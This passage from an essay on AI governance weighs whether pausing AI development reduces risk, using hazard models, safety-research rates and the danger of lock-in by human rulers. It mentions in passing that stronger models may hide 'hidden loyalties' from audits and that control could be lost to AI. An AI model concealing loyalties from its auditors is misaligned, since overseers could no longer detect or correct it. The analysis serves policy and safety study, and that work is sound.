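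This example leaves out measures that close many openings at once. A constitutional rule that no single person may command all of a country's military AI would cover both surveillance systems and robots, and it would keep working however fast they improved. So whether speed is dangerous depends partly on what kind of safeguards a country has.

The answer also depends on whether safeguards improve with technology or just with the passage of time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include an example in which danger grows with technology, but protective policies and tools improve with time alone, reducing the danger by a factor of (1 + *t*)² after *t* years. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the danger over all future years adds up to 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology grows faster, as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the safeguards can't keep up, so the danger adds up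 without limit and survival is impossible.

Courts and legislatures seem closer to this example than to Gan's model. They could use AI to draft laws or search evidence more quickly, but elections, public hearings and appeals take time partly because people need to understand what is happening and object to it. AI can help much more with tasks like auditing models for hidden loyalties or checking compliance with a treaty. A shorter decisive period therefore probably raises the risk of lock-in by human rulers more than the risk of losing control to AI.

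### What a pause has to produce

A pause can still be worthwhile if people use it to make the climb that follows less dangerous. In the least favourable of the early cases above, where step hazard rises with the square of speed, preparation has to remove about 8 percent of the later danger for the pause to break even. *H* after the pause is 1.47, plus 0.028 for the wait itself, compared with 1.386 for no pause.

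That isn't much compared with the effect of safety research in Gan's model, where a month of work at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Because the climb is shorter after the pause, researchers gain only five to six extra months before AI reaches the most dangerous levels, so they would need to remove about 1.5 percent of later hazard a month. But nobody has measured the real rate, and Gan chose 8.3 percent to match the AI Futures Project's estimate of what a risk ceiling could achieve.

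A year's pause at the midpoint has to achieve more. Even if step hazard is only proportional to speed, research would need to remove roughly 4 percent of the remaining danger each month to make up for a year spent with much more dangerous AI. If safety work slows after about a year with the real system, as Bostrom expects, research during a late pause could easily exceed that rate at first, but the pause could later stop being worthwhile.

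What people do during a restraint matters much more than the compression. If companies hold capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, spend 25 percent on safety research, and that safety research progresses as fast as Gan assumes, the risk falls by 58.6 points. If the safety research achieves nothing, the same limits raise the risk by 5.4 points. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, a ceiling on monthly risk delays AI by 52 months and raises the total risk by 20 points, because the smaller monthly risks add up over many more months.

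Preparing to prevent lock-in would include deciding who may command powerful AI, giving courts the staff to enforce those decisions, and setting an end date for any treaty that AI enforces. Governments could do most of this with or without an early pause. An early pause is worth more if it makes governments do work they would otherwise put off, and very little if they simply wait for it to end.

Preparation can also go out of date. In one of Gan's cases, half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end, while research becomes three times as productive as AI improves. The best time to start a year's pause then moves from the beginning to month 9, but waiting until then lowers the risk by only 3 points more than pausing immediately. Tests for hidden loyalties would probably go out of date too, since a stronger model may hide them in new ways. A rule against one person commanding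 every military AI should last much longer, which is a reason to settle such rules early and leave time for new tests later.
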